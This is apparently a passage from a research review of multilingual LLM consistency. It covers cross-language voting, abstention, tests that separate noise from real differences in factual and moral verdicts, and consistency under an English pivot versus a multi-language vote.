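On XCOPA, the plain vote did no better than guessing, although single verdicts were right nearly 59% of the time. The vote's accuracy is suspiciously low, because a vote would do this badly only if the wrong verdicts clustered on the same questions or the system handled ties poorly. The 14-point gap between SEMJ and the vote therefore overstates the benefit of reconsidering. A fairer comparison is with a judge that reconsiders its verdicts in one language. SEMJ beats that judge by between 0.5 points on Belebele and about four on Wino-X, but needs more computation.

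Stronger judges gained as well. GPT-4.1 went from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%.

The best evidence for the approach is that disagreement between the versions identified the questions worth reconsidering. The first time the judge reconsidered, it changed 5.7% of its verdicts where the versions mostly agreed, and only about half of those changes were corrections, so reconsidering achieved almost nothing. It changed about 18% where the versions disagreed more, and between two thirds and three quarters of those changes were corrections.

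Fu and Lu also report that oracle accuracy was higher with several languages than with repeated attempts in one. This is weak evidence for yes-or-no verdicts, because when two verdicts differ, one must be right. Oracle accuracy therefore mostly shows how often the judge's verdicts vary.

Accuracy peaked at the third round and then fell, while agreement kept rising, so a designer who watched only agreement would have run too many rounds. The choice of languages seemed to matter less. Accuracy on XCOPA was 63.4% with four languages chosen at random, 63.2% with four low-resource languages and 62.0% with four high-resource ones.

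### Abstaining when languages disagree

If reconsidering doesn't resolve a disagreement, the model can decline to answer. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, had a model propose an answer, criticise it in three languages related to the user's, and then decide whether to keep or withhold it. They counted a decision as right if the model kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. On exam questions in seven low-resource languages, GPT-4 made the right decision 67.8% of the time with criticism in related languages, 61.7% with criticism in English and 61.3% with criticism in the user's language. In high-resource languages, criticism in English worked just as well. The decisions were most accurate when the criticisms contradicted one another.

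GPT-4 is now an old model, and criticism can also mislead. In one example from *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), faulty criticism in Chinese leads the model to keep a wrong answer. The paper's method has the model decide several times without the criticism and several times with it. It uses the criticism only if the criticism shifts the decisions by more than the decisions made without it differ from an even split. So criticism counts when the model was undecided and the criticism changed that. With GPT-4o, this method beat that of Feng and colleagues by 1.3 points on exam questions and 2.4 on common-sense questions.

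The system in *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) translates a question into six languages, answers it in each, translates the answers back and picks the one most similar to the rest. It abstains if the answers are too dissimilar on average. The best score for Bengali rose from 24.5% to 42.0% and for English from 62.0% to 71.6%, but Yoruba fell from 39.0% to 29.4% and Japanese from 51.5% to 45.5%. Duwal attributes the Yoruba result to poor translation.

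Unlike ordinary accuracy, these scores give credit for withholding wrong answers and are then multiplied by the share of questions answered. This inflates the score of a model that is usually wrong. A model that is right 24.5% of the time could raise its score to 27.9% by abstaining on a random quarter of the questions. Duwal also used only 200 questions per language, and used those same questions to choose the cut-off for abstaining.

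When a model abstains, someone else has to do the work. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested a hate-speech filter on 3,017 English posts and on versions of them that mixed Tamil with English. The filter treated the two versions differently in 26.5% of cases. Sending all of these cases to human moderators reduced automatic mistakes but gave the moderators more to review.

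Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that languages share, so a system that abstains only on disagreement would still give those wrong answers. Such mistakes are common on at least one hard task. *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about which companies could work together, found that recent Qwen models gave the same wrong answer in both of the test's languages for 21.5% to 26.2% of questions. The figure was 38.8% for the smaller Gemma3-12B.

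The risk of a refusal may depend on the user's language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that a single confidence threshold accepts requests in English more often than requests in other languages. Comparing answers from a fixed set of languages could avoid this, because every user's question would get the same test, apart from translation errors. Feng and colleagues' method would not avoid it, because it picks different languages for different users.

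All these systems treat disagreement as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. That is reasonable for exam questions, but the model that condemned the wealthy parents in English and supported them in Chinese wasn't missing a fact. A reply that gave both verdicts and the reasons for each might serve the user better than a refusal or a verdict that the model had been trained to give in every language.

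## Whether differences between languages are noise or real differences of judgement

When a model gives one answer in Swahili and another in Spanish, its most likely answer may differ between the two languages, or it may be uncertain in both and the answers differ by chance. Whether to reason only in English or take a vote across languages depends largely on which is more common. Collecting more answers averages out chance variation but not systematic differences between languages, which a vote hides by keeping only the most common answer.

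One answer per language isn't enough to tell noise from a real difference of judgement. Suppose a model condemns the wealthy parents in the paternity-test dilemma 60% of the time in both English and Chinese. An English answer and a Chinese answer will then disagree 48% of the time by chance. If the model instead condemns them 60% of the time in English and 40% in Chinese, single answers will disagree only slightly more often, 52% of the time. Asking the question many times in each language makes the two cases easier to distinguish. If a developer takes the majority of 101 answers in each language, the two majorities will disagree about 4% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second.

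If the differences between languages are noise, the developer doesn't need a second language, because more answers in either one would settle on the same verdict. If they are real differences of judgement, more answers only make them clearer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the general rule that aggregation shrinks the variation from repeated runs and rewordings, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the model or the scoring method. If language has a real effect on verdicts, it is one of these fixed choices.

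### A flatter distribution or a different peak

Piratla, Jain and colleagues at Google (2025) turned this distinction into a test in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They start from the idea that a model gives every possible answer a score. Softmax, a standard formula, converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. They treat answers with the same meaning as one answer, so "Order of Santiago" and "orden de Santiago" share a score.

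They write the list of scores as αz. The direction z fixes which answers score higher than which, and in what proportion. The scale α fixes how strongly the model prefers the top answer. The source language is the one in which the fact was recorded, and every other language is a target. In a target language, one of two things can happen:

- Flattening: z stays the same and α gets smaller, so the same answer remains the most likely but wrong answers come up more often.
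- Shift: z changes, so a different answer becomes the most likely.

One of their questions comes from a Hindi Wikipedia article and asks when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established. The correct answer is 1992. With invented scores for three possible years, the two cases look like this:

| Language and scores | 1992 | 1990 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (3, 1, 0) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
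| Hebrew, flattened (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Hebrew, shifted (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 23% | 63% | 14% |

One Hindi answer and one Hebrew answer match 56% of the time if the Hebrew distribution is flattened and 27% if it is shifted. With enough answers in each language, the two majority answers almost always match in the flattened case and almost never in the shifted one. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in general, reducing chance variation raises agreement between the languages if the distribution was only flattened, and lowers it towards zero if the peak moved.

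Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero makes its answers stable but doesn't solve the problem of noise, because the stable answer isn't necessarily the one the model would give most often. At the default temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the Kreeda Bharti question averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. At zero it always answered 1986. Similarly, when asked about the draining of an Italian lake in 1878, it gave an average answer of 1875 at the default temperature and always answered 1870 at zero. This matters for the research on moral questions discussed below, much of which uses temperature zero.

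The flattening account makes a second prediction. Let p be the probability of the top answer in the source language, q its probability in the target language, m the number of possible answers and γ the target's scale divided by the source's. If the target is only flattened, then

q ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1 − γ) × ((1 − p) / p)^γ)

In the example, m is 3, γ is 0.5 and p is 0.84, so q must be at least 62%. If the model's confidence in Hindi were 99%, q would have to be at least 88%. Answers in different languages should therefore agree more on questions where the model's confidence in the source language is higher.

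### Ten answers to every question

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the single-language facts in ECLeKTic and a version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU that mixes several languages within one question. They sampled ten answers to each question at the default temperature.

ECLeKTic answers are free text, so the researchers turned them into vectors and measured the distance between the average source answer and the average target answer. Even correct answers differ in wording, so they also measured how far apart correct answers usually are. The source and target averages were within that range on about 90% of the questions. On the exam, they compared how often the model chose each option, and the equivalent figure was about 95%. They conclude that the differences between languages are noise in 90% to 95% of cases.

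The 90% is a share of all questions, including those that a model always answers correctly in every language. GPT-5 was right on 64.6% of the ECLeKTic questions in the source language and 58.6% in the others, and real shifts on a tenth of the questions would be enough to cause the whole six-point gap. The exam figure also makes the languages look more alike than a plain count would. If the top option differs between languages, the question counts as a mismatch only to the extent that the source language's top option lost support. An option that falls from 60% to 40% and loses first place adds 0.2 of a mismatch rather than a whole one. This softer count is reasonable because, with only ten answers, some changes of first place are bound to be chance.

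The distance between source and target fell steadily as the researchers averaged more answers, but this alone doesn't rule out a shift. Averaging reduces the noise in both languages, which brings the averages closer together even if the peak has moved. With a shift, the distance would stay above the usual distance between correct answers, however many answers the researchers averaged. Better evidence against a shift is that agreement rose with the model's confidence in the source language, as the formula predicts. The clearest results come from the roughly 18% of ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, where a program can compare the answers directly. With ten answers per question, the difference in accuracy between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of four models.

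Some of the remaining shifts came from translation errors rather than from the model. The researchers checked a few by hand and found, for example, that a festival called "Rock Basement" had become "Rock Cellar" in Chinese. In exam questions about whether a statement is right or wrong, the translation of "wrong" sometimes meant "bad".

Much of the noise seems to come from names. When the researchers translated a question but left its names in the source language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. But a name doesn't have to be common in a language for a model to recognise it. Models answered a question about the Indian town of Pavagadh correctly in almost every language, although its name appears on the web only in Hindi, Korean and English. The researchers don't know why models become less certain in other languages, and don't expect their findings to apply to languages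 that are rare in the training data.

These results are compatible with Ifergan and colleagues' finding that models often store separate copies of a fact for different languages. If the copies agree but one is weaker, the answers will look like a flattened distribution.

### Five translations against one detour through English

If the differences are noise, showing the model several versions of a question might also reduce them. Piratla and colleagues put a question and five translations into one prompt and took a single answer. They compared this with asking the question alone and with translating it into English before answering. Their score is the share of cases in which the model answered correctly in both the source and target languages.

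| Model | Question alone | Through English | With five translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 |

The five translations helped all five models and beat the English route for four of them. The paper's text says the English route beat the plain question for only two models, but its figures show three: both Gemini models and DeepSeek. DeepSeek gained 12.5 points from the English route, the largest improvement from any method.

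The comparison favours the five translations because they came ready-made from the dataset, whereas a working system would have to translate the question itself and would make mistakes. To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers left out translations in the source language's script, so a German question asked in Hindi had no translations in the Latin alphabet. The English route had no such restriction, and for facts recorded in English it could restore the original wording.

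The gain is also weaker support for the noise account than it seems, because it could come from the model recognising names rather than from errors cancelling out. The model struggled with names, and five translations give it the same name in several spellings.

The effect of adding translations also depended on the languages involved. Five translations helped all five models on questions recorded in English or Chinese and asked in Hebrew or Indonesian. On questions recorded in Hebrew or Indonesian and asked in the other of the two, they lowered the score for four of the five models, with GPT-5 falling from 46.6 to 31.0. The paper describes these results as consistent with the rest. They come from a small part of the dataset, but extra versions of a question shouldn't do this much harm if languages differ only by noise.

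### Moral verdicts from single runs

None of this automatically applies to moral questions. Each fact in ECLeKTic was recorded in one language and the model has to transfer it to the others, but moral views have no source language. Chinese writing about what children owe their parents isn't an imperfect copy of English writing on the subject, so there is no reason to assume that the model's verdict in Chinese is its English verdict with added noise.

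The studies of moral verdicts mostly report how often languages disagree, which isn't enough to tell noise from real differences of judgement. Farid and colleagues gave 13 models moral scenarios from four datasets. On the scenarios of English origin, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones in 18% of cases, from their Russian ones in 20% and from their Chinese ones in 21%. But a model that gave its usual verdict 90% of the time would differ from itself in 18% of cases if asked twice in English.

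One of their scenarios shows how hard a single disagreement is to interpret. Someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model has to decide whether this is a reasonable excuse. It accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian but rejected it in Arabic. In Arabic, it explained that the trainer could no longer train people effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. That is a reason to stop, so the explanation contradicts the verdict. In Russian, the model also described the trainer as ineffective, but accepted the excuse. The Arabic verdict therefore looks more like a slip than a real difference of judgement, though only repeated runs could confirm this.

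The written reasoning varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, their best performer, by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in five languages, with between 38% and 56% of the weight. In Hindi, duty-based ethics came first, with 38%. Noise would produce similar reasons with different verdicts, but so would a model that applied the same reasons more strictly in one language than in another.

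Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, looked at low-resource languages. They collected 2,170 scenarios of three lengths and had them translated and checked in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. They then tested five models at temperature zero. On single sentences, GPT-4 matched the answer key 96.5% of the time in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese, while Llama 3 8B scored 88.3% in English and 63.0% in Indonesian. On the longest texts, GPT-4 scored 91.1% in English and 82.0% in Indonesian.

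To see whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Most comparisons were not significant, meaning that the data didn't rule out chance. The researchers took this as a sign of inconsistency between languages, but a non-significant result can't support a claim that the languages differ, and it doesn't show that they agree either.

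The test was probably a poor choice. If there are about 700 scenarios of each length, GPT-4's ten-point gap between English and Vietnamese is more than six times its standard error, and a test on individual scenarios would have detected it easily. The researchers may have compared a handful of averages instead. Since every scenario exists in all five languages, a more suitable test would count how often the verdict changes in each direction between two languages.

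Even if the gaps are real, they may not reflect moral differences. The researchers removed scenarios with ambiguous or conflicting moral content, so the remaining ones were closer to a comprehension test. Their training experiment supports this reading, because the model, Llama 3 8B, seems to have learned a skill it could use in any of the languages. After training on correctly answered Indonesian examples, its score on Vietnamese sentences rose from 65.2% to 81.4%. On paragraphs, Indonesian training raised its English score to 84.5%, almost exactly what English training achieved.

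### Leniency in Chinese

The best evidence for a systematic difference comes from Li and colleagues, who compared English with Chinese. Each model's highest rate of changed verdicts ranged from 16% of dilemmas for the steadiest model to 36% for the least steady. Some of these changes may be chance, because the study ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero. But models were also more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese, and this difference was statistically significant.

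Flattening doesn't easily explain why the models blamed the narrator less often in Chinese. On a question with two possible verdicts, flattening pulls every probability towards 50%. The models already blamed the narrator in fewer than half of the dilemmas, so flattening should normally have made them do so more often.

The models' priorities barely changed, however. Li and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each combination of languages:

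log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + Σ β_d × (strength of consideration d)

P is the probability that the model blames the narrator. Each β_d measures the weight of one consideration, such as harm, loyalty or equality, and β₀ measures how harsh the model is before it takes any of them into account. β₀ differed between languages, but the ranking of the considerations stayed nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.88. In Chinese, the models seem to have applied much the same moral outlook with a higher threshold for blame.

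Averaging wouldn't remove this difference, because it isn't random error. It isn't a separate morality either, so a developer who wanted uniform verdicts might be able to correct it with one adjustment per language, without changing the model's values. Telling a model to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

Another possible cause is that the models simply reasoned less in Chinese about what the narrator had done wrong. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning.

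### Language without cultural cues

Some researchers use the differences between languages to get a wider range of views from a model. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) took statements about social norms that between 25% and 75% of human annotators agreed with, such as that it is fine to live with a roommate of the opposite sex. A model judged each statement three times, as an English-speaking, a Chinese-speaking and a Japanese-speaking assistant.

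They measured variety with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers giving each verdict (agree or disagree), scaled so that the maximum is 1. Three matching verdicts give 0 and a two-to-one split gives about 0.92. As a baseline, they used three differently worded English prompts with no cultural cue. Some versions gave the assistant a fuller persona, with a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

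| Model | Three English wordings | Short cue, in English | Short cue, in each language | Full persona, in English | Full persona, in each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.076 | 0.172 | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.050 | 0.096 | 0.176 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.048 | 0.086 | 0.218 | 0.170 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.465 | 0.070 | 0.469 |

The first column gives a rough estimate of noise. GPT-4o's verdict split on about 8% of the statements when only the English wording changed, and on about 23% when the language and the short cue changed, so rewording alone doesn't explain the extra variety. But much of it comes from the cue. Telling GPT-4o in English that it was a Chinese-speaking or Japanese-speaking assistant raised the entropy to 0.172, and when it was given a full persona, changing the language added almost no variety.

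In preliminary experiments, changing the language without any cultural cue did not increase variety, which is why even the simplest version of the method tells the model which language it speaks. If this finding held generally, most of the moral differences between plain translations would be noise. But the finding is preliminary, and it seems to conflict with the consistent leniency that Li and colleagues found in Chinese. The two studies may still be compatible, because Li and colleagues also used a cue, telling models to think as native speakers.

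High entropy can come from either a range of opinions or confusion. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models, had by far the highest scores with several languages. If it understood Japanese poorly and chose answers at random, its entropy would rise, as it would if it had learned a Japanese point of view.

### The test on a moral dilemma

Repeated sampling needs no answer key, so it works for moral questions too. For the paternity-test dilemma, a researcher could proceed as follows:

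1. Write several English versions of the dilemma with different wording, and have different translators produce several Chinese versions.
2. Offer at least three verdicts, such as "the parents were wrong", "both sides were wrong" and "nobody was wrong".
3. Ask each version a few hundred times at the default temperature, in fresh conversations.
4. Compare the distribution of verdicts between languages with the variation between wordings in the same language.
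5. Repeat this with many dilemmas, and check whether the differences go in a consistent direction.

It takes many runs in each language to tell a real difference from noise. If answers in both languages are evenly divided, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance with 100 answers per language. With 400, the same is true of differences below about seven points. One run per language is far too few, because the same prompt can produce different answers. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variation in outputs to repeated runs of the same prompt.

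Several wordings are needed because a difference that repeats across runs could still come from how one translation was worded. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses ten runs of one prompt to measure noise and 30 rewordings to measure the effect of phrasing, then compares both with the spread between models. A study of language could use the same design, comparing languages instead of models.

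Three possible verdicts give a better test for flattening than two, because flattening shrinks the log-odds between every pair of answers by the same factor. Suppose that in English a model blames the parents 60% of the time, both sides 30% and nobody 10%. If the log-odds halve in Chinese, the shares should be about 47%, 33% and 19%. If they are instead 47%, 10% and 43%, the most common verdict is the same, but something other than noise has changed, because "nobody was wrong" has overtaken "both sides were wrong". A test based only on the top answer, like Piratla and colleagues' test of the exam questions, would miss this.

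No published study seems to have combined all these steps, but two come close. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models a 36-item moral questionnaire in eight languages, 100 times per model in each language. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described them. If language made no difference, the ratio of the variation between languages to the variation expected from repeated runs would be about 1. It ranged from 282 for equality to 2,336 for care, which is too large to be explained by chance.

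Differences between languages may still not be moral differences. Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 8B gave higher average ratings in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese on all six of the questionnaire's moral dimensions. They could simply be choosing higher numbers in some languages, whatever the statement. GPT-4o mini's results are more informative because it scored higher on care in the first group of languages (4.64 against 4.27) but higher on equality in the second (3.08 against 2.59). However, rating a statement about oneself isn't the same as judging a dilemma, and all four models are now old.

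The other study, *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026), asked six leading models to rate how acceptable actions were in short moral scenarios, in nine languages from Danish to Bengali. The reported totals imply about 20 ratings of each scenario for every model and language. When a scenario involved institutions but didn't say outright that they had failed, the average ratings for different languages had a standard deviation of between 0.04 and 0.34 on a five-point scale. If single ratings vary by half a point, an average of 120 of them is uncertain by about 0.05, so the smallest of these differences could be chance, but the largest almost certainly aren't. Even the largest are small, though, and changing the language never moved an action from clearly unacceptable to acceptable.

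Powdthavee also looked for a pattern that noise wouldn't produce. If the differences reflect experience, answers should differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions, as measured by indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom. Across all nine languages, the correlation was weak and not significant (0.16). Without Chinese it was 0.52 and significant, but Powdthavee excluded Chinese only after seeing the results and treats the finding as a hypothesis for a new study. In the first of the two studies, where the scenarios named the institutional problem directly, none of the predictions held.

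### Defect or cultural content

A difference between languages that persists when the question is repeated can still be a fault. Farid and colleagues found that Hindi verdicts matched the judgments of Hindi speakers less well than English verdicts matched those of English speakers. If the Hindi verdicts expressed Hindi speakers' views, they should match at least as well. They also found that Qwen3.5 models improved greatly in Hindi and Arabic, and less in English, as they grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Limited ability would explain this more easily than culture would, although the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in Hindi and Arabic than some smaller ones.

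Li and colleagues point out that bilingual people also tend to judge more leniently in their non-native language, and suggest that the models' behaviour might then not be a failure of alignment. But the comparison doesn't support the cultural reading much, because people show the effect because a language is foreign to them, whatever the values of its native speakers. If Chinese is something like a second language for a model trained mainly on English, the model's leniency in Chinese may have nothing to do with Chinese morality.

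One argument for keeping the differences is that the right answer sometimes depends on where people live. Powdthavee gives the example of tax evasion, which is plainly wrong where taxes pay for schools and the law applies to everyone, but may be reasonable where officials steal the money, because the state has not met its own obligations. In the ambiguous scenarios, models tended to be stricter in Danish and Japanese and more permissive in Hindi and Bengali. Powdthavee argues that training models to be consistent across cultures may even out the variation that would make their moral reasoning legitimate locally.

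There is also direct evidence that language gives access to local knowledge. Wang and colleagues asked for people in various professions and checked whether the Chinese names that came back belonged to real people in the right profession. This was true of 88% of the names when the prompt was in Chinese and 73% when it was in English with the same cultural cue. A model that reasons about a Chinese family in Chinese might similarly draw on knowledge it would miss in English. Wang and colleagues accept that variety isn't always desirable, for example on whether murder is acceptable.

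Both sides could accept that a model should take local conditions into account and still disagree about whether it should infer them from the language of the question. Farid and colleagues do not treat language as a direct proxy for culture, and the tax example shows why. A Bengali speaker in Copenhagen pays Danish taxes, and a Spanish speaker may live under any of some twenty governments. If the state of the tax office changes the right answer, the model needs to know which country the user lives in. It could ask, and then give a Dane living in Dhaka advice that fits conditions there.

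## Which method gives the same answer in every language

If translation were perfect, an English pivot and a vote over a fixed set of languages would both give every user the same answer. But real translations contain mistakes. A pivot relies on one translation of each question, so a single mistake can change the answer. A vote can still give the same answer despite a mistake or two, but only when the languages mostly agree.

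### A toy model of translation error

An invented example illustrates this with rough numbers. A question has two possible answers, and the model always gives the same response to the same text. Each translation independently has a 10% chance of flipping the answer. Two users ask the question in different languages.

With an English pivot, the users get the same answer if neither translation flips it or if both do. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

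Under a five-language vote, the system makes five translations for each user. Suppose the model would give the same answer in all five languages if the translations were perfect. The vote then changes only if at least three translations flip the answer:

- Three flips: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- Four flips: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- Five flips: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

That adds up to 0.9%, so the users agree 0.991² + 0.009² = 98% of the time.

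Now suppose the languages split three to two even with perfect translations. The majority answer still wins in three cases:

- None of the three majority votes flips: 0.9³ = 0.729
- One of the three flips, but so does at least one of the other two: 0.243 × 0.19 = 0.046
- Two of the three flip, and so do both of the others: 0.027 × 0.01 = 0.0003

The total is 77.5%, so the users agree 0.775² + 0.225² = 65% of the time, well below the pivot's 82%. With a four-to-one split, they agree 91% of the time.

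In this model, voting gives more uniform answers than a pivot when the languages already agree, and less uniform answers when they are closely divided. If every question were either unanimous or split three to two, voting would give more uniform answers overall as long as fewer than about half of the questions were split. But a developer who wants uniform answers worries most about the split questions.

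The 98% also depends on the five translations going wrong independently, which they often won't. All five start from the same sentence, and if the model misreads it, the mistake can end up in every translation. In the Hindi problem about pen pals, the word for "each" was in the wrong place, which could mislead a translator into any language. If every error were shared in this way, all five votes would flip together and the users would agree 82% of the time, as with the pivot. If half the errors were shared and half independent, the figure for unanimous questions would be about 90%.

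Models can also make the same errors in related languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models' answers agreed more often between similar languages, such as English, German and French. A vote that includes all three probably gets fewer than three independent answers from them.

A pivot can use repetition too. If the system translated each question into English five times, with independent errors, and took a vote, users would agree 98% of the time on every question, because no other languages could cause a split. Elhady and colleagues found that taking a majority over many answers removed much of the harm from translation errors. Neither repetition nor adding languages would help with a sentence that the model misreads every time.

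### When the set of languages depends on the user

Even with perfect translations, a vote can give users different answers if the set of languages varies by user. Suppose a model's answers to the paternity-test dilemma condemn the wealthy parents in English and Spanish but support them in Chinese and Japanese, and the designer adds the user's language as a fifth vote. If the French answer condemns the parents and the Korean answer supports them, the vote is three to two against the parents for a French speaker and three to two in their favor for a Korean speaker. With any fixed set of five languages, both users would get the same verdict.

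The added vote changes the result only when the other languages are nearly tied. Replacing the whole set of languages has a larger effect. If a vote among French, Spanish and English decided the answer for French speakers, and a vote among Korean, Japanese and Chinese decided it for Korean speakers, French speakers would get a unanimous verdict against the parents and Korean speakers would get a unanimous verdict for them.

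A set of languages that varies with the question is less of a problem. Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his degree. The model predicted from his name that the information would be in Spanish, reasoned in Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata. When it used English instead, it answered the University of Buenos Aires. If it also chose Spanish when a Japanese speaker asked about Stiglitz, both users would get the same reasoning. But the model chooses after reading a prompt in the user's language, so its choice may still depend on that language.

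### Factual recall with one language and with thirteen

Diskind and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these methods. They tested six models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast) on the general facts in CLIKE and the single-language facts in ECLeKTic. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply, including its own, matched the correct answer, and the researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand.

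The experiments varied which languages the model used, whether it used them in one reasoning chain or in separate ones, and how it combined the answers. They also counted the tokens each method used. For the vote, a model with instructions in the user's language read all the answers and picked the most frequent one, instead of a program counting matching answers.

On ECLeKTic, going through other languages improved recall for all six models. The margins of error suggest that these detailed results come from a single model. The votes use the majority rule on CLIKE and the minority-aware rule on ECLeKTic.

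| Method | CLIKE, all languages | CLIKE, questions in English | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the user's language | 54.6% | 66.5% | 38.4% |
| Reasoning in the user's language | 62.1% | 72.6% | 44.6% |
| Vote over 13 answers in the user's language | 61.2% | 70.0% | 50.6% |
| English pivot | 66.2% | 66.5% | 47.6% |
| One language, chosen by where the fact comes from | 70.4% | 75.5% | 53.1% |
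| Vote over a fixed set of languages | 72.3% | 74.1% | 54.0% |
| Language chosen afresh 13 times, then a vote | 75.0% | 77.7% | 59.3% |

Voting across languages beat the pivot by about six points on both tests. But a single well-chosen language came within two points of the vote, and choosing the language 13 times did best. This suggests that finding the right language for a question matters more than combining answers from all of them.

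Each language also needs its own chain of reasoning. When the model used a second language within the same chain, it kept its first answer 99% of the time.

The pivot might have closed much of its gap with the vote if its prompt had included a step for thinking before answering. The model was instructed only to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. On questions that were already in English, the pivot scored 66.5%, the same as a direct answer, while thinking first in English scored 72.6%.

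The English column also includes the fairest test of whether the gain comes from using several languages or just from taking several answers. A vote over 13 English answers scored 70.0%, and the vote over languages scored 74.1%. But a single chain of English reasoning scored higher than the 13 English answers, at 72.6%, probably because those answers used the same prompt as the direct answer, which didn't ask for reasoning. The vote over languages beat the single chain by only 1.5 points, and each score has a standard error of about one point.

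### A rule for facts that few languages know

The minority-aware rule should suit facts like those in ECLeKTic. It gives the model the same list of answers as the majority rule but adds a note that the majority may be wrong and that some languages may have better information on the topic. The model must justify its choice before answering.

With the fixed set of languages, this rule scored 54.0% on ECLeKTic and the majority rule scored 53.4%. The difference is smaller than the standard error of either score (0.7 points). On CLIKE, where the facts are available in most languages, the majority rule scored 0.2 points higher.

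Neither rule came close to using all the correct answers available. On ECLeKTic, oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one language answered correctly, was 79.3% for the same set of languages. On about a quarter of all questions, the model had a correct answer available but picked a different one. Oracle accuracy somewhat overstates how much a better rule could gain, since some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Still, telling the model that the majority might be wrong did little to help it find the right answer.

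The minority-aware rule could also make answers less uniform. It asks a model, prompted in the user's language, to choose which language to trust on the topic, so two users writing in different languages could start with the same 13 answers and receive different ones. Counting the most frequent answer leaves little room for such judgement. Diskind and colleagues report consistency for the fixed-set vote but don't break it down by rule.

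### Consistency beyond accuracy

To measure consistency on CLIKE, Diskind and colleagues had a model judge whether the answers to the same question in two languages meant the same thing. To allow for differences in accuracy, they grouped the pairs as both correct, one correct or both wrong, and calculated

expected consistency = Σₛ P₀(match | s) × P₁(s)

Here s is one of the three groups, P₀(match | s) is how often pairs in that group matched under the old method, and P₁(s) is the group's share of pairs under the new method. Any consistency above the expected figure is a separate gain.

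| Old method | New method | Old consistency | New consistency | Expected from accuracy | Separate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Reasoning in the user's language | 49.8% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 1.7 |
| Direct answer | One language chosen by the model | 49.8% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 4.3 |
| Direct answer | Vote over languages | 49.8% | 74.1% | 68.1% | 6.0 |
| Reasoning in the user's language | One language chosen by the model | 58.5% | 70.8% | 67.8% | 2.9 |
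| Reasoning in the user's language | Vote over languages | 58.5% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 4.5 |

The vote raised consistency by 24 points over direct answers, and accuracy accounts for 18 of those points. A regression that held accuracy constant gave a coefficient of 0.89 for the vote, so the odds of two answers matching were about 2.4 times as high as with direct answers.

All the gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001). These p-values somewhat overstate the certainty, because each fact produces dozens of pairs that share the same answers, but a gain of six points would still be hard to explain by chance.

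The separate gain probably comes mostly from wrong answers that match. Two correct answers should match under any method, and a correct answer shouldn't match a wrong one. Apart from mistakes by the judge, that leaves pairs where both answers are wrong, so the vote seems to have given more users the same wrong answer. This doesn't make anyone better informed, but it is still an improvement for a developer who cares about equal treatment.

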